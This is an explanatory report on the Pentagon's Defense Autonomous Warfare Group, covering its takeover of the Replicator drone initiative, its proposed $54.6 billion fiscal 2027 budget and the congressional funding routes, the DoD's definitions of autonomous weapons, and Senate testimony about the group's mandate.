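# The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and its $55 billion budget request for fiscal 2027

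## What is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and how is it funded?

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is an office of the U.S. Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). It works to get drones and other uncrewed vehicles into military use quickly. The Pentagon set it up in 2025 inside U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees forces such as the Navy SEALs, officials told The Washington Times (2025) that November. It took over Replicator, an earlier effort to field thousands of cheap drones. The group's director described its mission as matching what commanders ask for with what engineers can develop and what industry can produce, in the *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), written for a Senate hearing in March. Since June 2026, another Pentagon office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager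 for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS), has overseen the group and its funds. A larger body may follow. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want an Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), led by a four-star officer, to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

In spring 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year. All but about $1 billion of that was to come from a party-line bill, separate from the laws that fund the Pentagon each year. The group's future therefore depends unusually heavily on budget procedure.

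Sources use two names for the group. Marks and the Pentagon's memos call it the "Defense Autonomous Warfare Group". Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) uses "Working Group" under its headline and "Warfare Group" further down, and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, used "Working Group" in its account of a Senate spending bill. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group is a separate panel that advises senior officials when they review new autonomous weapons.

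### Drones and autonomous weapons

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard that operates in the air, on land, on water or underwater. The term covers both a small quadcopter that a soldier steers by video link and a boat that navigates an ocean on its own. Most uncrewed systems are commonly called drones.

The Department of Defense's standing policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), makes finer distinctions. A remotely operated platform is actively controlled by a person elsewhere. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group must be a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a certain model. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an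 operator". This class includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can watch and stop but which do not need the person's approval to fire.

The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, shows how the classes differ. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy a truck with an Altius. If the soldier flies it by hand all the way into the truck, it is remotely piloted. If the soldier marks the truck on a screen and the drone steers itself to the target, it is semi-autonomous. If the drone searches an area, picks out a truck and attacks it, it is autonomous, even if the soldier can call off the strike.

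The real Altius could count as either autonomous or semi-autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, it can carry out an entire mission on its own, and Anduril has marketed it as a weapon that an operator supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that a person still makes the final decision on each target. If so, forces have used a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, and the difference is partly in procedure, which is easier to change than hardware.

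The Department of Defense directive allows for this. A weapon with both modes generally needs the same special approvals as a purely autonomous one. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must also approve it before it goes into use. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a base against incoming attacks on short notice, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive, so the definitions may change.

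A drone budget therefore covers much more than an autonomous weapons budget. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, however autonomous they are, so a surveillance drone or a robotic supply boat belongs only in the drone budget. Much of the money also pays for things other than vehicles. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the $53.6 billion in the party-line part of the request was for "all unmanned efforts", including training, maintenance and operations. DAWG would not receive everything the Pentagon wants to spend in this field. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* puts the total for drones and for defenses against them at nearly $74 billion. Readers cannot tell from either figure how much would go to weapons that choose their own targets.

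### How the Pentagon gets money

Federal fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026 and ends on September 30, 2027. The budget process starts with the president's request, a proposal with no legal force. Congress responds with two separate laws.

The first is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy act, which the House and Senate armed services committees write. They use it to set policy, create or end programs and state how much each program should get, but it provides no money. The money comes from a second law, the defense appropriations act, which a second pair of committees writes. The four committees work separately and can arrive at different sums for the same program. By August 2026, three of them had produced their versions for fiscal 2027, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026).

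An appropriation lets the Pentagon commit money up to a limit. An obligation is a binding commitment of that money, such as a signed contract. The outlay occurs when the Treasury pays the contractor, which can be years later for complicated equipment. Obligations can also lag well behind the law that provides the money. Congress approved roughly $150 billion in extra defense money in 2025, and the Pentagon had obligated only half of it almost a year later, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

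The administration split its fiscal 2027 defense request between discretionary and mandatory funding. Congress grants discretionary funding through the annual appropriations bills. Mandatory funding comes from other laws, and most of it goes to benefit programs such as Social Security, which pay out without a new vote each year. The law firm Holland & Knight, in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), puts the discretionary part of the request at $1.1 trillion and the mandatory part at $350 billion. DAWG's $53.6 billion was in the mandatory part.

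The mandatory route is attractive because of the Senate's voting rules. Most bills there need 60 of the 100 votes, because a minority can otherwise prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster). A procedure called reconciliation lets certain bills on spending, taxes and the debt limit pass by simple majority. A party that controls both chambers and the White House can use it to enact a budget bill without any votes from the other party, as Republicans did in 2025.

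When Congress has not finished the annual spending bills by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) explains that this stopgap law keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. That is an inconvenience for most offices, but the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group hopes to grow more than two-hundredfold and would not get that increase while the resolution lasted. In fiscal 2025, the military spent the entire year under a continuing resolution for the first time.

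Congress can write exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies, into a stopgap spending bill. In late November 2026 the White House sent Congress a list of anomalies that included money for the Golden Dome missile defense project, CBS News reported in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

### One purchase, two routes

Imagine that DAWG wants to buy 1,000 attack drones at $100,000 each, for $100 million in all.

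In the annual budget process, the Pentagon's comptroller and the White House budget office, which both answer to the president, can cut the order from 1,000 drones to 800, or drop it, before the request reaches Congress. If the order survives, the armed services committees consider it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). They might approve all 1,000 drones but forbid delivery until the drone has passed a test against radio jamming. Other members can propose amendments on the floor, and the House and Senate then have to agree on one text.

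The appropriations committees meanwhile examine the same order for price and timing. They might, for example, grant $80 million but hold back $20 million of it until DAWG reports on the test. Their bill must also pass both chambers, and the Senate's 60-vote threshold gives the minority party leverage. Its senators can refuse to support the whole bill unless it contains a condition they want, even one unrelated to drones. In late 2026, some Democrats were demanding that any funding law restrict money for the war with Iran. The president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

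If this process runs past October 1, the order will probably stall. Stopgap funding laws normally bar the Pentagon from starting new programs or raising production rates, so DAWG could not order a drone it had not bought before unless Congress included an exception, called an anomaly.

Once the appropriation is law, DAWG can sign the contract, which makes the $80 million an obligation. Procurement money usually stays available to obligate for three years. The Treasury might then pay out $10 million in the first year, $50 million in the second and $20 million in the third, as the drones arrive. The Pentagon still needs Congress's agreement to make larger shifts of money between programs. In June 2026 the White House sought to move $1.5 billion to pay for a radar plane, the E-7 Wedgetail. The House agreed to move classified Air Force funds but blocked taking money from the Navy, as Novelly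 (2026) reported in *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*.

Under reconciliation, the same $100 million follows a different path after it leaves the White House. The House and Senate must first adopt a budget resolution, which the president does not sign. The resolution gives each armed services committee a total for new spending but does not list individual purchases, so Congress does not vote on the drones at this stage. If either chamber fails to adopt the resolution, there can be no reconciliation bill to fund the drones or anything else planned for it.

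The armed services committees then write the spending provisions. They can list the 1,000 drones, or provide a much larger sum for "uncrewed systems" and leave the details to the Pentagon. The appropriations committees, which cut the order by a fifth in the annual process, have no formal role. Senate debate time is limited. Minority senators can force votes on amendments, including one to strike the drones, but they can block the bill only if enough majority senators join them. When the margin is narrow, a handful is enough.

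Conditions are harder to attach on this route. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. The $100 million would survive an objection because it is plainly spending, but a clause requiring a human to approve every strike could be challenged because its purpose is policy. The president can sign or veto the bill like any other.

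Contracts and payments then work as before, except that DAWG would have up to five years to spend its money, according to the Pentagon official who spoke to Task & Purpose. But reconciliation makes it harder to buy a second batch of drones. A continuing resolution extends the previous year's annual appropriations but not programs paid for through reconciliation, as the Senate Appropriations Committee points out. When the first $100 million is gone, the factory has no further orders until Congress passes another law. The Pentagon says reconciliation gives it more flexibility for large, one-time investments, according to MeriTalk's summary. That argument fits the first batch of drones but is weaker for a force that will need replacements every year.

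None of the 12 annual spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law by November 30, 2026, IBTimes UK reported in *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, and the government was running on stopgap funding due to expire on December 11. Nearly all of DAWG's increase depended on the $350 billion reconciliation bill. That bill appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers on January 3.

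## Why did it replace the Replicator initiative?

DAWG is the Pentagon's second recent attempt to field cheap drones quickly. Under the first, Replicator, the Pentagon promised thousands within two years. A couple of months before the deadline, the program had delivered only hundreds, according to an officer who helped run it. DAWG took it over in 2025. The Pentagon called this a successful transition, while The Wall Street Journal reported that delays were one reason for it. Some evidence supports each account.

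### Thousands of drones in two years

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous, "attritable" uncrewed systems, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, by August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that attritable systems are cheap enough for the Pentagon to accept a higher risk of losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops. A large fleet of cheap drones spreads firepower over many targets and can force an enemy to fire interceptors that cost far more than the drones they destroy.

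Replicator was also meant to test whether the Pentagon could buy new technology faster, according to *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history by Hicks and her former speechwriter. Many military inventions reach the prototype stage but never enter mass production, a gap known as the "valley of death". If Replicator could get one kind of weapon into mass production, the Pentagon could repeat the method with others, hence the name. Drones suited the test because the armed services had neglected them. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard study based on 29 interviews, quotes a former official who called such programs "autonomy orphans", ranked below ships and fighter jets.

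Replicator had no office of its own. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon created in 2015 to bring in commercial technology, coordinated the work, while the services nominated systems and led the buying. Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chaired a committee that met every quarter to settle disputes. To save time, officials took steps at the same time instead of one after another. For example, a regional command, the Joint Staff and a service usually pass along a memo to confirm that troops need a weapon, but under Replicator they could confirm this together on one secure call. Hicks approved the first group of systems in under four months, compared with the one to two years the same steps can take.

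Officials have named only a few of the systems, although more than 30 companies had won awards by November 2024. The best known is AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that can circle in the air until its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The Pentagon has also confirmed Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X, and the C-100, a small quadcopter from Performance Drone Works. Anduril's Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle, is reportedly included too.

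### A budget assembled from other programs

In March 2024 Hicks put the cost of the first round at about $1 billion, split roughly evenly between fiscal 2024 and 2025. She had launched Replicator too late to include it in the 2024 request, and Senate appropriators did not want the Pentagon to start programs outside the normal budget cycle. Her team therefore planned to use money already in existing programs, transfer some from other programs with Congress's approval, and request the rest for 2025.

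| Fiscal year | Publicly known sum | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $300 million requested | Transfers from other programs |
| 2024 | More than $200 million | Annual appropriations |
| 2025 | $500 million requested | Annual appropriations, which Congress never passed |
| 2025 | $500 million | The 2025 reconciliation law, for the same kind of system |

These sums can't be added to get a reliable total. The Congressional Research Service treats the $300 million and the $200 million as separate, but Hicks and Sherman write that appropriators took money the Pentagon had offered to transfer and put it into the 2024 law, so the two sums may overlap. They also write that the published 2024 figure was lower than the real one. The Pentagon and Congress had agreed to keep the details vague because the exact budget lines would have revealed what kinds of drones Replicator was buying.

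The money also came late. Congress passed the 2024 appropriations six months into the fiscal year. The full-year continuing resolution for 2025 then left a funding gap that the reconciliation law did not fill until July, less than two months before Replicator's deadline.

### How many drones arrived?

The main public evidence comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first part of Replicator at DIU until early summer 2025. That August, at Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) panel in Washington, he said that by the time he left, the team had delivered "hundreds of drones" and thousands more were on contract and still being produced.

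Other sources give the same figure, but they are not fully independent. The Congressional Research Service cites the Brookings panel for its statement that only hundreds had reached the field by summer 2025. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the Congressional Research Service in a November investigation, but also interviewed a dozen people, including officials and executives who had worked with Replicator. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025) attributes the figure to several current and former officials.

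Allen's count also stops about two months before the deadline. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry met the goal on time, and that it may have done so since. Replicator could have come closer to its goal by the end of August than "hundreds" suggests. But the goal was to have thousands of systems in the field, so a signed contract for thousands does not meet it.

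The Pentagon has not published the target, the number delivered, the full list of systems or the total value of the contracts. Some executives with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that even they did not know the target. When DefenseScoop asked for an update around the deadline, a defense official declined to discuss cost or progress. Hicks and Sherman defend the secrecy as a way to keep China's military from learning what was coming. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results, and some members of Congress complained that they too had trouble getting information.

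### Why did it fall short?

The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed criticism in September 2025. The foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft relayed its findings, as did the radio station WJBC, which carried a summary by Newsmax.

Some systems were unreliable. During exercises, a faulty rudder caused one uncrewed boat to lose control, and equipment problems delayed a drone launch. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable to jamming of GPS and communications, which is likely in a war in the Pacific. The Switchblade 600 had already struggled against jamming.

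Other systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials selected them. The Journal also judged BlackSea Technologies' GARC boat a poor fit for long-range missions. Some sources told The Washington Times that DIU had favored newcomers whose products were still prototypes. Aditi Kumar, DIU's principal deputy director at the time, said at Brookings that the team combined systems ready for mass production with bets on new ones, and that some of the bets did not achieve everything they needed to within two years.

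Cost was another complaint. A Switchblade 600 costs roughly $100,000, while Allen said the small piloted drones used throughout Ukraine cost about $1,000. The two are not interchangeable, since the Switchblade is larger and has a longer range. Price alone also can't explain the shortfall, because half of Replicator's planned $1 billion would have bought 5,000 Switchblades.

Slow production probably mattered more. Kumar recalled that before Replicator, AeroVironment was still building the Switchblade 600 in single digits, so the company had to expand from almost nothing. Hicks and Sherman note that high winds and wildfires in Southern California interrupted its manufacturing in early 2025. Industry sources told The Washington Times that the Pentagon's buying rules made it difficult, if not impossible, to get from contract to delivery in the time Hicks had allowed.

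Politics may have added to the delay. One former official told the newspaper that the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took office. Another said the services cut back their purchases during the change of administration, so DIU had to buy drones itself. Both spoke anonymously. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Replicator's "enormous strides" in written testimony that June.

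The hardest problem was software. A commander with thousands of drones from different companies needs orchestration software, which lets one operator direct many of them as a group. In GovCIO's *Pentagon Ramps Up Tech Development for Replicator Program* (2025), Kumar gave an example of the goal, in which an airborne drone finds a target and passes it to a vessel better placed to attack. In the exercises the Journal described, software often failed to identify targets or coordinate the vehicles. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon also had trouble buying any program that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack.

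Replicator's leaders were slow to anticipate the software problem. Kumar told the Brookings audience that in August 2023 she had thought mainly about getting more hardware out, but software turned out to be "the real challenge". The team first had to spend about six months gathering test and combat data from across the Pentagon, because developers could not build autonomous systems without it. Kumar said the difficulty also rises sharply at around 30 systems, and Replicator was supposed to field thousands. The main software effort came with the second group of selections, which the Pentagon announced in November 2024, nine months before the deadline.

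Former officials reply that critics judge Replicator too narrowly. "We wanted to fill gaps and create a more competitive marketplace," Kumar told the Journal. By that standard, ordering an unproven boat from a new company could be worthwhile even if few boats arrived by August 2025. About three-quarters of the companies that had won awards by November 2024 were not traditional defense contractors. Allen said Replicator had helped the Navy start building what could become the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. He also described an Army brigade that had owned no modern drones before Replicator. Its commander later considered the drones some of his most lethal weapons, though his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

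Kumar and Allen helped run Replicator, so they have reason to judge it kindly. Their argument persuasively defends the individual bets, but it does not excuse missing the numerical target. Hicks had publicly set that target with a two-year deadline, and Kumar acknowledged that risky bets used up resources the team needed to meet it.

### The move to Special Operations Command

By late August 2025, Replicator was leaving DIU. DefenseScoop reported that the unit's director, Doug Beck, had resigned and that another DIU official had told an industry conference that Replicator was a "prototype effort" that DIU was handing to the services. On September 26, The Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator was instead moving to a new group under SOCOM called DAWG, which had less than two years to deliver. Hicks and Sherman learned of the move from that article.

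In November, the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire Replicator portfolio had "transitioned" from DIU to the "newly formed" DAWG. Hegseth had named Lieutenant General Francis Donovan, SOCOM's vice commander, as director. DAWG's stated purpose was to buy and field drones quickly for specific missions. But the Pentagon described Replicator as one of many cases in which the department had gone around its own buying system, and said Hegseth meant to fix that system instead.

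DAWG inherited only the first part of Replicator, the drones themselves. The second part, Replicator 2, bought defenses against small drones. In August, Hegseth had ordered its resources moved to Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), the Pentagon's lead body for countering small drones.

Insiders disagreed about the choice of SOCOM. Several told The Washington Times that Replicator was meant to benefit the whole military and that the move could limit the other services' access to it. Others pointed to SOCOM's long record of developing new equipment and said Replicator was always going to leave DIU, although nobody had settled where it would go. Kumar called the move "natural". One former official worried that DAWG would forget what the earlier team had learned, including that large, established contractors often cannot raise production quickly.

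In December two senior officials said publicly that the effort had survived. "It's alive," Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, told a defense forum in California. Breaking Defense reported that the command was testing the drones in simulations and in live exercises away from the western Pacific. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said DAWG was working on "larger drones, one-way attack drones," which destroy themselves when they strike. Smaller drones were the responsibility of Drone Dominance, a separate program to buy cheap attack drones in bulk. Michael did not mention range, but Breaking Defense interpreted "larger" as "longer-range" because distances in the Pacific are much greater than those on the Ukrainian front.

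The handover therefore moved responsibility from a technology office to a military command and shifted the emphasis toward bigger drones. It also replaced the missed August 2025 deadline with one before late September 2027. U.S. officials have warned that China could try to seize Taiwan as early as 2027.

Indo-Pacific Command was still the main customer, and the strategy was the same. Paparo argued that the United States does not need to control the air and sea around an ally if it can deny that control to an attacker. The deputy secretary of defense, now Stephen Feinberg, continued to oversee the effort. DAWG also inherited the unsolved problem of making different companies' drones work together.

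Sources disagree on what to call the change. The Pentagon's statement supports "transferred", and Hicks and Sherman similarly write that Replicator "transitioned" to DAWG. Paparo said it had been "renamed". The Defense One commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* says the Pentagon "officially dissolved" Replicator in late 2025, but it cites no order doing so and adds that DAWG absorbed the initiative.

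The evidence best supports saying that Replicator was "transferred". The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* still described it as led by DIU on September 19, 2025. The January 2026 update no longer said that DIU led it, but still treated Replicator as a current initiative. JIATF-401 also announced its "first Replicator 2 purchase" that month, so the Pentagon was still using the name after the supposed dissolution.

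## What is the group charged with doing?

DAWG's director, Army Major General Steven Marks, set out its mandate on March 5, 2026, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on small drones. The hearing was mostly about another program, Drone Dominance, and the two Pentagon witnesses who ran it, Owen West and Travis Metz, answered most of the questions. The transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), is one of the two best public sources on how DAWG works. The other is an interview that the group's first director gave that May.

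Marks told the senators that the Pentagon had set up DAWG to unify its efforts and "synchronize operational demand with technical innovation and industrial capacity". This is difficult because different organizations control each part. A combatant command, such as Indo-Pacific Command, directs forces from all the services in a region, but the services buy most of the equipment and have the ties to contractors and to Congress. In Defense One's *Q&A with SOUTHCOM commander Gen. Frank Donovan* (2026), Donovan, who was DAWG's first director, compared the commands and the services to Olympic rings that don't touch. A commander may need a drone that no service considers its responsibility. Donovan saw DAWG as an extra ring that could link the other two.

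In his written statement for the hearing, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, Marks (2026) cited Russia's Rubicon unit as an example. Rubicon is well funded, buys its drones centrally, develops its own tactics and trains its own operators. In Ukraine it targets artillery and supply hubs behind the front line. Marks concluded that a military has to organize itself around drones as well as own them. Rubicon is only a partial comparison, because it fights and Marks described no combat role for DAWG. He called his own group a "proof of concept" for work that spans all the services.

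### Leaders and staff

Donovan ran DAWG for nine months before taking over U.S. Southern Command (SOUTHCOM), which covers most of Latin America and the Caribbean. Marks was running DAWG by March 5, 2026, so Donovan must have started by about early June 2025. DAWG was therefore at work in some form well before The Wall Street Journal reported its existence that September.

SOCOM housed the group, and Donovan's superiors there were General Bryan Fenton and then Admiral Frank Bradley. But Donovan told Defense One that he was really working for Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, because Feinberg "held the resources". In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that Feinberg was working "in partnership" with Donovan and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on Replicator's goals.

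That arrangement changed when DRPM-UxS took over supervision of the group, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that by October SOCOM was absorbing the group into a new task force.

Marks did not tell the senators how many people work for the group. He said its staff included trained personnel from every service and experts it had picked for their experience in similar "high-stakes, technology-driven operations". The Washington Times reported that the Navy SEALs and the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, were heavily involved.

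### From a commander's problem to a drone in the field

DAWG's work starts with a commander's problem. Donovan wants commanders to tell the group what they need to be able to do, without naming a product. He told Defense One that vendors, many of them retired officers, often pitch equipment that suits a single exercise and has no future after it. Commanders also change their minds. A request for an explosive boat can turn into one for a surveillance boat, and then into something else, until the manufacturer no longer knows what to build.

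One customer is SOUTHCOM, which is setting up its own Autonomous Warfare Command to work out with DAWG what equipment it needs, Task & Purpose reported. Donovan said most of the systems SOUTHCOM is considering are for surveillance, to help partner countries watch jungle and distant stretches of sea. Indo-Pacific Command's problem is distance. Marks told the senators that the region calls for attack drones with much longer range than current designs, and that the subject had come up at the command's conference a week earlier.

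DAWG then looks for candidates. Its first batch came from Replicator. According to Donovan, staff visited operators and commanders in the field to ask what they needed, then brought in the companies and the officials responsible for buying. Together they cut the list by almost a third, dropping companies that could not produce in quantity or whose products lacked an open architecture, meaning that other companies' software and equipment could not plug into them.

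The surviving products went through what Donovan called "sprint development centers", where operators, vendors, engineers and buying officials worked side by side. New products could replace those that disappointed. Marks described much the same method, in which operators stress-test the equipment and engineers make changes on the spot. Indo-Pacific Command also ran the simulations and live exercises that Admiral Paparo described in December 2025. The operators who test a system work out how to fight with it, and the services then train everyone else.

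Donovan said the Pentagon and small companies tend to get stuck in a circular conversation. Officials ask whether a company can expand production, the company asks how large the order is, and the officials reply that it depends on whether the company can expand. To avoid this, DAWG chose the product first and then paid to help the company grow. This shifts some of the risk from the company to the government, because the factory may be ready before anyone knows how well the weapon works in war.

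Upkeep is simpler for attack drones than for aircraft because an attack drone destroys itself. As Donovan put it, "it ain't coming back", so a contractor can't expect 20 years of maintenance work. Donovan would keep a design for two or three years, then upgrade its software or replace it. The services would spend less on repairs but would still need to train operators and buy replacements.

### A test in the Georgia woods

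At the hearing, Marks did not describe a DAWG exercise or trace any DAWG system from start to finish. Metz did give the senators numbers for nearly every step of a test that Drone Dominance had just finished at Fort Benning, Georgia, which followed a similar sequence.

Military operators helped design test missions that resembled combat, and Drone Dominance then invited 25 companies to compete. Over 14 days, about 100 service members, mostly from the Army, the Marines and SOCOM units, flew the companies' drones after only two hours of training on each. One mission was to send a drone 10 kilometers and hit a target in a forest where radio signals travel badly. Some companies avoided the radio problem by controlling their drones over a long fiber-optic cable. Others used software that recognized the target over the last 100 meters.

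The operators scored each drone's performance and separately said whether they would take it to war. Metz said the program was basing its purchases on those two judgments. The winners were to receive orders for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, or about $150 million, with delivery to roughly 17 units over the next five months. Three more rounds would follow at six-month intervals, with harder missions, larger orders and lower prices. The goal was to get below $2,000 per drone by the end.

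Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked about upkeep, which she put at about 70% of a typical weapon's lifetime cost. She also asked where the some 300,000 drones the program planned to buy would go. Metz replied that units would use up most of them in training within months. He thought proper training would consume hundreds of thousands of drones a year.

Other senators doubted that the schedule was fast enough. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, who had just returned from Odessa, said Ukrainians were revising their drones every two weeks. Metz answered that the six-month cycle applied to the physical drone, and that companies could retrain the software inside it every week or even every night.

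The Fort Benning test is only a rough guide to DAWG's work. A unit can afford to crash a $5,000 drone many times in two weeks. Boats and long-range drones generally cost more and need more room, so DAWG would probably have to run fewer live trials and more simulations.

### The division of labor

Senator Roger Wicker's opening remarks, published as *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, give the clearest account of how the DAWG's work differs from Drone Dominance's. He said Drone Dominance focuses on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera on the aircraft. These drones weigh less than 20 pounds and belong to group 1, the Pentagon's lightest class. He said the DAWG "will lead on larger one-way attack drones and small unmanned boats."

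Michael had described the same split between small and large drones three months earlier, so Wicker's account of the aircraft has support from inside the Pentagon. His account of the boats is less certain. Wicker invited Marks to explain his plans for both kinds of weapon, but Marks mentioned neither in his opening statement.

The boundary could also move. Wicker asked West where the money for group 2, the next size up, would come from. West said his team knew group 1 best but hoped to run the same kind of competition for group 2 if funds became available. That would take Drone Dominance into heavier drones, closer to the ones Wicker had assigned to DAWG. Nobody at the hearing settled who would be in charge.

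JIATF-401, led by Brigadier General Matt Ross, is responsible for defense against drones. Marks told Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska that DAWG focused on offense and that Ross's task force handled the equipment and training for defense. Later, Senator Angus King of Maine asked whether defense was part of DAWG's mission, and Marks said, "It would be. It is." The two answers are consistent if he meant protecting DAWG's own drones from attack, but he did not elaborate.

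Offense and defense are hard to separate, because one way to stop a drone is to ram it with another. The second round of Drone Dominance, planned for August 2026, would involve both. JIATF-401 would try to knock down every drone the companies flew, while the organizers blocked satellite navigation and communications.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) deals with commercial companies. Its *Autonomous Warfare* page calls its role a "commercial engine" and lists selection competitions as its main tool. The page ties that role to the Pentagon's new sub-unified command for autonomous warfare and does not mention DAWG. ExecutiveGov's *Jarred Conley, David Payne to Lead 2 DIU Portfolios* describes the job of DIU's autonomous warfare director as turning the military's requirements into systems that troops can use, which is very close to DAWG's own mission. Donovan's staff also met companies and chose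 among them directly, so DIU was not a drone maker's only route into the Pentagon.

Marks also directed a separate working group, chaired by Feinberg, on whether American industry could make enough small drones. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set it up. Its members came from DIU and three Pentagon offices concerned with industry and finance, and it had to report to Congress by April 1. When Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island asked about the group's progress and whether it was the DAWG, Marks replied, "That is the DAWG," but moments later he explained that the two were separate.

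Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina said he read about a new drone effort every week or so, and asked how the Pentagon avoided duplication. West said his team kept in touch with senior officers, and that the services' best drone pilots all knew one another. He added that central funding let his program concentrate its purchases and push prices down. Marks said DAWG had people from every service and worked directly with commands in the field. Neither man described any power to stop a service from starting a program that another already had.

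### Coordinator or program office?

Some evidence suggests that DAWG coordinates other organizations' programs, and some suggests that it runs its own. Its role affects how much money it needs, because buying weapons requires a large budget, while coordination requires mainly staff and authority.

Marks's language mostly suggests that DAWG is a coordinator. He spoke of unifying and synchronizing, and credited DAWG with "deconfliction across our Services", which means keeping the services from getting in one another's way. Task & Purpose reported that Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, called DAWG a "pathfinder" that finds the best technology and works on integrating it.

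Drone Dominance shows how loose that coordination can be. Marks wrote that insights from DAWG "powered" the program, and at the hearing he cited it as a way his group was delivering weapons. But West named a Pentagon testing office and a Navy engineering center as the partners that helped him run the program, and listed DAWG among the "teammates" that helped fit the drones into the wider department. Metz said he worked closely with DAWG but gave it no role in the Fort Benning test. So the 30,000 drones from that test should count as Drone Dominance's achievement, even if DAWG's advice helped.

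DAWG also inherited Replicator's systems, decided which to keep and helped fund expansion at the companies it favored. Wicker said Congress had given the group "significant funding" through the 2025 reconciliation law. Marks wrote that it had used such money efficiently and claimed that it had shortened development times, though he gave no before-and-after figures.

Together, these accounts describe an office that selects, tests and helps fund certain weapons, then leaves the services to train with them and keep them supplied. Who signs the production contracts is less clear. Donovan told Defense One that DAWG can "work with the service acquisition authority", the officials who approve a service's purchases. That suggests the services sign the contracts, but neither he nor Marks described an actual one.

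The budget request implies a much broader role for the group. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it would extend "coordinated departmental oversight" to all uncrewed efforts. Under Donovan, DAWG had spent its nine months choosing among products that Replicator had already collected. Marks did not describe the broader role in March.

### What officials would not discuss

Marks declined several times to give details in open session. When Hirono asked about drones for the Pacific, Marks offered a classified briefing. When King asked about underwater vehicles, Marks said he could not say much about "what we are doing in the undersea environment". His wording implies that DAWG is doing underwater work, although Wicker had mentioned only boats.

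Marks was equally guarded about LUCAS, saying only that he was "familiar with" the one-way attack drone, which American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136. Wicker said U.S. forces had used it against Iran a few days before the hearing, the first time the United States had sent such drones into combat. LUCAS is the kind of weapon that Wicker assigned to DAWG, but Marks's testimony does not show that the group developed or bought it.

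Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona asked whether AI was helping to choose targets in that operation. Marks again proposed a classified briefing. Kelly then asked, without reference to any secret system, whether a person must make the final decision to strike or a drone can attack by itself once someone has activated it. Marks answered that every weapon, and every commander who uses one, must comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly doubted that this body of law had dealt with the issue.

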